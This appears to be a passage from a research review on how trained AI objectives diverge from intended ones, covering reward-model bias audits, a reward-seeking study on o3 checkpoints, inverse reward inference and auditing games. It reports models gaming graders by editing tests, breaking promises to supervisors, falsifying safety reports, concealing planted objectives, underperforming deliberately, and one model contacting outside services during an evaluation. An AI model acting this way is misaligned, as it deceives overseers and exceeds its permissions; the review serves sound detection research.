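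Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome they were trained to predict. They compared the 3% of patients that each algorithm ranked highest.

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
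| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, so a rank measure over all patients would have shown little difference between them. The groups of patients selected using them differed more. A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the chronic conditions. Selecting 3% by predicted cost raises that share by 7.5 percentage points, and selecting by predicted health raises it by 11.8, so the cost algorithm achieves about 64% of the health algorithm's improvement over random selection.

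The table also limits how much the cost group and the health group can overlap. The groups are about the same size, and the share of patients who are Black differs by 12.6 percentage points, so at least one patient in eight must differ between them. The true overlap could be much lower, because replacing one White patient with another leaves the shares unchanged.

Another simulation produced a larger change, raising the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Starting from the commercial score, the researchers replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' recorded health from the year the algorithm's predictions covered, and it never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient. It is therefore a better measure of the racial disparity in the score than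 of what a new algorithm would achieve.

A better score might also make little difference if the people using it already correct its mistakes. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

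The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the combined score, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at equal scores fell by 84%. However, an objective swap can compare only scores that someone can calculate, and the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and assumed that these were the ones with the greatest needs.

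Social media companies face a similar choice of objective. Their feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and viewing time, although people may engage with posts they would rather not see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, and asked users which tweets were the kind they wanted to see.

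Users rated the tweets the algorithm selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. The algorithm clearly succeeded when judged by that proxy, but it brought almost no improvement when judged by users' stated preferences.

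Milli and colleagues then selected tweets by users' ratings instead of engagement. From the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated, they kept the ten with the highest ratings, counting yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. They didn't need the reweighting that off-policy estimates rely on, because every candidate already had a rating. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

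Whether this feed is closer to the intended objective depends on whose intentions count. Readers got more of what they asked for, but someone who wanted less hostility between political groups would have seen only part of the improvement they hoped for. How the researchers broke ties also mattered, because a three-level scale produces many of them. When they favoured tweets without hostility instead of choosing at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more tweets from their own side than in the other two feeds.

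Two unrelated methods of choosing ten tweets from twenty would have five in common on average, so an overlap of 50% would mean no agreement beyond chance. The same ratings are used to choose the tweets and to measure their value, so the average value of the new feed is likely to be too high, just as estimates of regret can be. Half of the pool had already been selected for engagement, so the experiment can't show what users would have chosen from everything on the platform.

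Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, also studied the platform, with 715 US users. They labelled the basic human values expressed in posts and compared them with how much the feed amplified each post. They attribute the feed's misalignment to tensions in engagement itself. If that is right, predicting engagement more accurately won't bring the feed closer to users' values.

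### Changing one feature of an output

To repair a reward model, a developer needs to know which features of an answer affect the scores it gives. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can suggest a length bias that doesn't exist, because long answers may also be correct more often. Suppose 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, and a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for length. Long answers will score 0.3 points higher on average.

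In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead measure the causal effect of a feature, which is the average change in score when the feature changes and everything else about the answer stays the same. They have a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each answer to add or remove the feature. But GPT-4o also changes other things. For instance, it nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change nothing else.

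Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewritten versions, leaving the original out:

if the answer has the feature: score after removing and restoring it − score after removing it

if the answer lacks the feature: score after adding it − score after adding and removing it

The estimated effect is the average of these differences. In one test, researchers measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One review started with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewritten version has typos,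 so comparing them correctly shows no effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting errors cancel on average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature. A rewriter would break the first condition if it added polite phrases when making answers more helpful but left them in when making answers less helpful. The second condition fails if a reward model penalises length only in untidy answers. Both rewrites would tidy the answer, so the estimate would show no length penalty, even though the model would still penalise long, untidy answers.

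In the full vowel test, the researchers took reviews that started with a vowel and put typos into a growing share of their words. The plain comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. The researchers also measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. As long reviews became more likely to be positive in the test data, the plain comparison changed greatly and the single rewrite drifted below zero, but the double rewrite did not change.

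These differences also appear with widely used reward models. The plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may mainly reflect the data used to test for it. They also examined a reward model meant to correct length bias and other biases in an earlier model. The improvement on length was smaller than the plain comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

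The method requires no access to the reward model's internals and is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. A developer could use the method to investigate the problem Lai and colleagues described in 2026, in which a reward model may choose a kind reply because it has bullet points. Removing the bullet points and then restoring them would show how much they add to the score.

A change that raises a reward model's score does not necessarily reveal a fault in the model. If adding flattery raises the score but not the ratings of careful experts, the reward model has a bias. If adding length raises both, some of the effect may be intended, because longer answers can be more complete. Measuring the gap therefore requires having people rate the same rewritten pairs and putting the effects on scores and ratings on a common scale. It also helps to report the effects of adding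 and removing flattery separately, because they may differ in size.

Reber and colleagues do not establish how an effect on scores affects a model trained on those scores. A bias towards a feature the policy almost never produces would do little harm early in training, as with answer E.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

A trained model's aims are harder to vary than the length of an answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changes what a model believes its grader rewards to tell whether the model seeks the grader's approval or the intended result. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs change the model's behaviour, and calls its method contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning.

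They start by describing an imaginary world in which, say, OpenAI's automated grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A language model expands the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tune one copy of the model under test on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

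gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. A gap of zero could mean it ignores both or gives them equal weight.

The researchers added the opposing party after their first attempts failed. In those attempts, the documents described only one party's preferences, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party that was. The models' reasoning showed that this happened because a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and so adopted the style the law was said to prefer. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this inference.

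Most of the tests use harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, because they come up in almost any coding task and neither option is better. A model that already uses double quotation marks 98% of the time can increase that rate by at most 2 percentage points, however strong the effect. The researchers therefore usually convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, so that changes near 0% or 100% count for more.

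To validate the method, the researchers trained three model organisms from the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each model was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

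The researchers blame the model organism for this failure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders, and the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. When asked directly whom it tried to please, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named graders 99% of the time. The user-pleasing model's gaps had also moved towards users compared with the original model's. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. It also implies that the method detected a change in a model's aims more reliably than it identified the strongest aim.

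Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On the short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to seek what graders reward. Redwood had also noticed more explicit reward-seeking in the gpt-oss model than in the Kimi model.

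The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, the leadership and EU law all grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

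| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and kept it when the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost, the opposite of what a model that followed its developers would have done. Its 9% rate is therefore not evidence of a commitment to honesty. Before any of this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed little. A task that tempted the model to falsify safety reports gave a similar result, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

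### Whether beliefs about the grader cause the gap

Fine-tuning a model on millions of words may change more than its beliefs about graders. Comparing two fine-tuned copies removes the side effects they share, much as rewriting twice removes shared rewriting errors. For example, both early copies broke the promise less often than the original checkpoint, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. This affects the gap only if it affects the two copies differently.

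Other side effects of fine-tuning can distort the measured gap. The three model organisms acted as their chosen party wanted in 67% to 72% of a separate set of cases before fine-tuning, and in 37% to 46% afterwards, although each still favoured its own party over the others. The procedure had weakened the trait it was meant to measure, so the measured gaps may be too small. The researchers didn't broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts, which might have revealed other changes.

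Random variation between training runs is less likely to explain the largest gaps. The researchers repeated one fine-tuning setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation is probably larger, because these runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier version of the procedure. But it would have to be far larger to produce a 78-point gap.

The method also depends on models believing odd claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership has strict views on quotation marks. The researchers used AI graders to search about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt, read the most suspicious ones, and found one in which a model considered that the information might be false. The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, so models may have disbelieved the claims without saying so. If later checkpoints found the claims about users and leaders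 less believable than those about graders, the gap would grow even if what the models were seeking had not changed. A late checkpoint did rate the documents as slightly less realistic than an early one did, but the drop was similar for all parties.

A model may also believe something without recalling it during a task. Every o3 checkpoint answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but later ones mentioned the information more often while working, so part of the growth in the gap could come from better recall. To check this, the researchers kept only the responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. Fine-tuning also affects whether a response recalls the preferences correctly, so the early and late responses that remain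 may differ in other ways. The result makes better recall a less likely explanation, but doesn't exclude it.

Graders may also come to mind more easily in coding tasks than users or company leaders do. The researchers suggest replacing the company leaders with an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, but haven't tested this. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems and on the broken-promise task, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and their evidence comes almost entirely from short programming tasks. In longer tasks, a model may fail to recall the documents, so a small gap there wouldn't show that the model ignores its grader.

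Putting the conflicting preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model decided to follow users because it expected graders to reward that choice. When the researchers tried this version, it detected aims they had planted with explicit instructions. But it did not show o3 becoming more reward-seeking during training, and some gaps were smaller at the late checkpoint. GPT-5.5's gaps in favour of the grader were 19 and 40 points, but they changed to −9 and −5 when the researchers added a single line hinting at a hidden task.

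The researchers conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints. I think they have strong evidence that the prompt version is unstable, but part of their argument is circular. They expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and they treat the increase found by document fine-tuning as evidence that this method works. The two models from Redwood are better evidence, because an outside group trained them to cheat and the method found larger gaps in both. Fine-tuning removes the obvious cue from the prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that more capable models might notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

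### From a shift in behaviour to harm

The size of a gap doesn't measure harm, even when beliefs fully explain the gap. The increase from 33 to 86 points after training on cheating concerns a choice between two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, so users lose nothing whichever one the model picks. Breaking a promise is worse, but the harm depends on what the promise protected, which the experiment doesn't measure.

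The gap also compares the model's behavior under two beliefs that the researchers chose, while harm in use depends on what the model already believes and how often the situation arises. If an agent faced a similar conflict once in every 1,000 tasks and the late checkpoint's rates carried over, it would break between 9 and 87 promises in 100,000 tasks, depending on what it thought its grader wanted. Someone would still have to judge the outcomes to estimate how much intended value was lost.

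A small gap does not guarantee safety either. A model that broke its promise 90% of the time, regardless of what it believed about the grader, would have a gap of zero.

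## Inferring a trained model's objective

Researchers can test a particular suspicion about a model's objective by changing what the model believes about its grader. Without such a suspicion, they must first estimate the learned objective from the model's outputs, stated choices or training record, and then compare it with the intended objective.

### What behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a given policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to choices. Skalse and Abate explain that the result is usually ambiguous even when the assumption is correct.

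Suppose the coding assistant always gives answer D, and an auditor correctly assumes that it picks whichever answer it scores highest. Every reward function that ranks D first fits this behaviour. One of them ranks E last, as the intended objective does, and another ranks E a close second. The auditor therefore can't predict what the assistant would do if D were unavailable.

An assistant that sometimes gives other answers reveals more. Rearranging the earlier formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength λ gives

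score = λ × log(probability after training / reference probability) + a constant.

The table applies the formula to the faulty proxy with λ = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Probability after training | Log of the ratio | Log of the probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.004 | −4.4 | −5.6 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.028 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.172 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| D | 0.149 | 0.758 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
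| E | 0.001 | 0.038 | 3.6 | −3.3 |

The log of the ratio rises by 2 from each answer to the next, as the proxy score does. It ranks E first, although the assistant gives E less than 4% of the time. An auditor who ignored the reference policy and assumed that more probable answers have higher scores would rank the answers by the last column. That column puts E below D and C, so the auditor would miss the fault.

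Skalse and Abate prove that mistakes in the assumed model of behaviour can cause severe errors in tasks with many steps. One common model assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. If so, a policy determines the reward function up to changes that preserve the order of policies. A wrong estimate of how random the choices are doesn't alter that order. But a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or effects of actions can lead to a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. For example, potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used to construct it. At any other, part of the shaping doesn't cancel, and because potentials can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward. These are worst cases, and restricting the set of candidate reward functions may rule some of them out.

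A model that gives a single answer has no later steps, so neither of those errors can arise. However, Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and this does apply to single answers. If a model chooses one of two answers 50.25% of the time, the opposite objective would produce almost the same behaviour. An auditor would need to observe over 100,000 choices to identify the favoured answer with 95% reliability.

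The auditor also cannot learn the behavioural model from the same data, because a system that maximises a score behaves exactly like one that minimises the opposite score. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest overall explanation does not solve this problem.

### Reconstructing rewards from language models

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply the ratio in the table to language models, using only sampled answers. For each prompt, they take one answer from the model after training on human feedback and four from the model before that training. They then train a network to give the highest score to the answer from the model trained on feedback. With enough data, the network's scores approach the log of the ratio, plus a constant for each prompt.

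To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and tried to recover each one from the outputs. Spearman's correlation between the reconstructed and original scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. They also trained new policies on the reconstructions. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

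This is good evidence that the method recovers the proxy, but weaker evidence that it recovers the learned objective, because the researchers graded every reconstruction against the reward model used in training. If a model had learned an objective different from its proxy, a perfect description of that objective would have received a low grade. The method also describes only what training changed, because any aim the model had before training affects both sets of answers and cancels out of the ratio.

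Beigi and colleagues then split the network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and looked for those unusually active on known examples of reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, a score based on these features ranked a random hacked answer above a random ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy score. But choosing the features required about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so the method is better suited to finding more cases of a known fault than to discovering a new one.

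Earlier work, such as *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), treated all pairs of outputs as equally informative. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reconstruction of the reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. Its experiments used small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. The reward came from a public toxicity classifier, so the reconstruction could be compared with the true reward. The table compares three versions of the method on one of the models. AUC is the probability that the reconstruction scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one, and STARC distance measures how far the reconstruction is from the true reward.

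| Version | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on pairs with small or wrong score differences | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on errors found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

By Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version that classified texts best was further from the true reward than the standard method was, although they write that it had the lowest distance. They prove that the extra constraints leave fewer reward functions that fit the data, which helps only if the true one is still among them. The constraints treat the trained model's output as the better of each pair, but sometimes it will be the more toxic one. Forcing the reconstruction to fit those pairs could push it away from the true reward, which might explain the larger distance.

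The researchers also retrained a model with reconstructed rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic with the new method, compared with 9% with standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% with the true reward. The reconstruction was therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but this is only weak evidence about whether the method could recover the many aims of a general assistant.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

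Instead of studying a model's ordinary outputs, researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

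P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

A good fit means the choices are coherent, whether or not anyone intended them. Larger models' choices fitted better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted utilities also appeared to depart from what developers would want. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

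Forcing a choice may create some of these preferences. An indifferent model still has to answer, and if it breaks ties the same way each time, the fitted utilities will show a strong preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings did not replicate in a case study where the model could also choose indifference. In the paper's wider tests of five leading models, trivial changes such as reversing the list of options or asking for a number instead of the full text often shifted survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

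Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single ranking exists. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people to sacrifice in a car accident. If a model prefers x to y and y to z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y or y over z. The models broke this rule more than random variation could explain, even with the wording and the order of options fixed.

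Choices can break this rule and still fit a Thurstonian model in which outcomes have different spreads. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The Thurstonian model then predicts that y will be chosen over z 92% of the time but x over z only 74% of the time, although both figures come from the same ranking. Cycles are stronger evidence against such a model, because no choice of spreads can produce them. In one cycle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The seven models had 7 to 35 billion parameters, so size may partly explain why Mazeika and colleagues found so few cycles in the largest models.

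Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, picking one at random for each answer. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. An average utility could hide a ranking that a model uses only occasionally. But two to five rankings were also needed to explain several models' choices about half-lives, which have a single correct order. Extra rankings therefore don't always reflect competing values, and may reflect uncertain knowledge instead.

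Even coherent utilities may not affect what a model does in its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the main experiment, the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Three AI judges compared entries written under different prompts without seeing the prompts.

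| Comparison between two prompts | How often the first produced the better entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Writer described as "world-class" or as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instructions show that the models could write better entries and that the judges could detect the improvement. The models wrote worse entries when the prize was a harmful outcome, so they did not ignore the prize altogether. But offering a model an outcome it had ranked highly did not improve its work. The experiment tested only effort on writing tasks, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which stated preferences did predict models' donation advice and refusals.

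The form of the question can also affect the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models about the preferences of a person described in the prompt. If a model estimates that this person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another, it should also estimate that the second could cost $80 more before the person stopped preferring it. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the answers about maximum prices and those about price differences were too inconsistent for any single utility function to fit both. The study concerns a user's preferences rather than the model's own, but it gives auditors a useful check, which is to fit utilities to one kind of question and see whether they predict answers to another.

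### Describing a reward in words

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use a model's training record instead of its stated choices. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It builds a short list of objectives in plain words that together predict the reward:

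1. Draw a random pool of prompts and keep those on which the current list predicts the reward worst, averaged over the checkpoints.
2. Show a language model the successive checkpoints' answers to these prompts, along with the objectives already found, and ask it to describe the main trend.
3. Have a judge model score answers against each proposed objective, and select the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
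4. Add it to the list only if other judge models, given its description, score answers similarly, and if its average score follows a regular curve during training.
5. Repeat until the list has the desired number of objectives.

The prediction error is

Obj-Error = √(average over checkpoints of the mean of (reward − predicted reward)²),

where each mean covers answers from that checkpoint. The predicted reward is a simple function, such as a weighted sum, of an answer's scores on the listed objectives.

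The coding example shows why several checkpoints help. Suppose the current explanation gives every answer its intended score, so it is wrong by 18 points on E and correct on the rest. On answers from the reference policy alone, Obj-Error is only 0.57. Adding answers from two later checkpoints, which give E 4% and 26% of the time, raises Obj-Error to 5.7. The next round would then concentrate on prompts that lead to E.

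Chen and colleagues tested the method on rewards they had built from three known objectives, and on open reward models for chat, summaries and other tasks. They report that it consistently captured over 90% of reward behaviour. To calculate this figure, they trained a new policy on the discovered objectives and divided its average true reward by that of the policy trained on the true reward. The figure is therefore not the share of variation in reward that the objectives explained. The ratio also doesn't subtract the reward that the model earned before training. If the model already earned 80% as much as the policy trained on the true reward, a ratio of 90% would mean that the new policy had recovered only half of the improvement. Adding a constant to all the rewards would also change the ratio.

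One experiment used an open reward model that was meant to make a chat assistant helpful. Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded specific advice, longer answers and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Nobody had planted this last incentive. The method found a misaligned objective, as judged by a language model, in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model to list objectives after seeing a sample of answers never found one, and checking 15 objectives that people had written in advance found one in 44.1% of trials. A single run of Obj-Disco can easily miss a fault, but if runs were independent, five would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

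People found it hard to recognise the objectives in outputs. Given example answers chosen to illustrate an objective, participants picked the right description out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for random examples. In another test, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four answers, each from a different model. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, more often than any other.

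Obj-Disco requires checkpoints and the reward signal, which outsiders rarely have. In a small comparison, a version that used only the first and last checkpoints found serious misaligned behaviour in one trial out of four, while the full version found it in three. Obj-Disco also explains the reward signal, so it mainly helps measure the gap between the proxy and the intention. For the coin-collecting agent, a correct account of the reward would mention only the coin, not the place the agent had learned to go.

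### Blind tests with planted objectives

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered a reward-hacking objective that the model had been trained to conceal. This shows that auditing can work, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

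Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent that can run many trials. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing programming tests by writing in the expected answers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a trial counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the success rate when the agent had ordinary chat access and, in most cases, one additional tool.

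| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated search for bad behaviour (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

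The three best tools worked only when a helper model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write its own, its success rate was no better than with chat alone, and it never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the trials that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating. Sometimes the agent saw the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For the model that hard-coded expected test answers, one tool highlighted features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

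The way the researchers trained a behaviour into a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either good replies alone or good replies and penalties for confessing. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of trials on models trained with documents and good replies alone. On models trained with conversations and penalties, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped on the easiest models but lowered success on models trained with penalties.

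These rates probably overstate the agent's ability, because it knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Many of the behaviours are also habits, such as becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation, which are easier to find than a model's objective.

### Planted and naturally arising objectives

Objectives that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a naturally arising behaviour may be spread more widely. They also chose behaviours they could describe in a sentence, and a natural objective might not be so simple to describe. But a model that was never trained against confessing might reveal its objective when asked.

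Nobody planted the permissiveness that Obj-Disco found or the reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 checkpoints, but neither case had a known right answer to check the method against. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour best represents future frontier models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

The uncertainty matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in the easiest group of models. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability to 12%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest group, it would lower the probability only to 44%.

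## Counting departures in the outputs of frontier models

Most published audits of frontier models don't try to recover a learned objective. They count departures, meaning outputs that satisfy the scorer but fail the intention, and report

departure rate = number of departures ÷ number of outputs examined.

In the coding example, only answer E is a departure, so the departure rate is the probability of E. It rises from 0.1% for the reference policy to 63.2% for best-of-1,000. Auditors can calculate this rate without reward functions or utilities, but they need a way to recognise a departure.

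### Ways of recognising a departure

For code, evaluators can show an agent some tests and hide others. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has earned a passing score without doing the job. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with a judge model and a check for edited test files, on programming problems where agents could easily cheat. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests also can't separate cheating from ordinary mistakes, since a program with an unintentional bug may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Either way the user gets a broken program, but a mistake isn't evidence that the model was pursuing the wrong objective.

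Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity with a task that nobody can pass honestly. If the tests require a different result from the instructions, every pass is a departure, and the honest response is to report the conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once created an impossible task through a configuration error. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes how the model kept looking for a solution and contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. A departure rate measured on impossible tasks may be much higher than the rate on tasks a model can pass honestly.

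Other benchmarks plant shortcuts in tasks that can also be solved honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an established set of coding and command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. This removes the judge's errors for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

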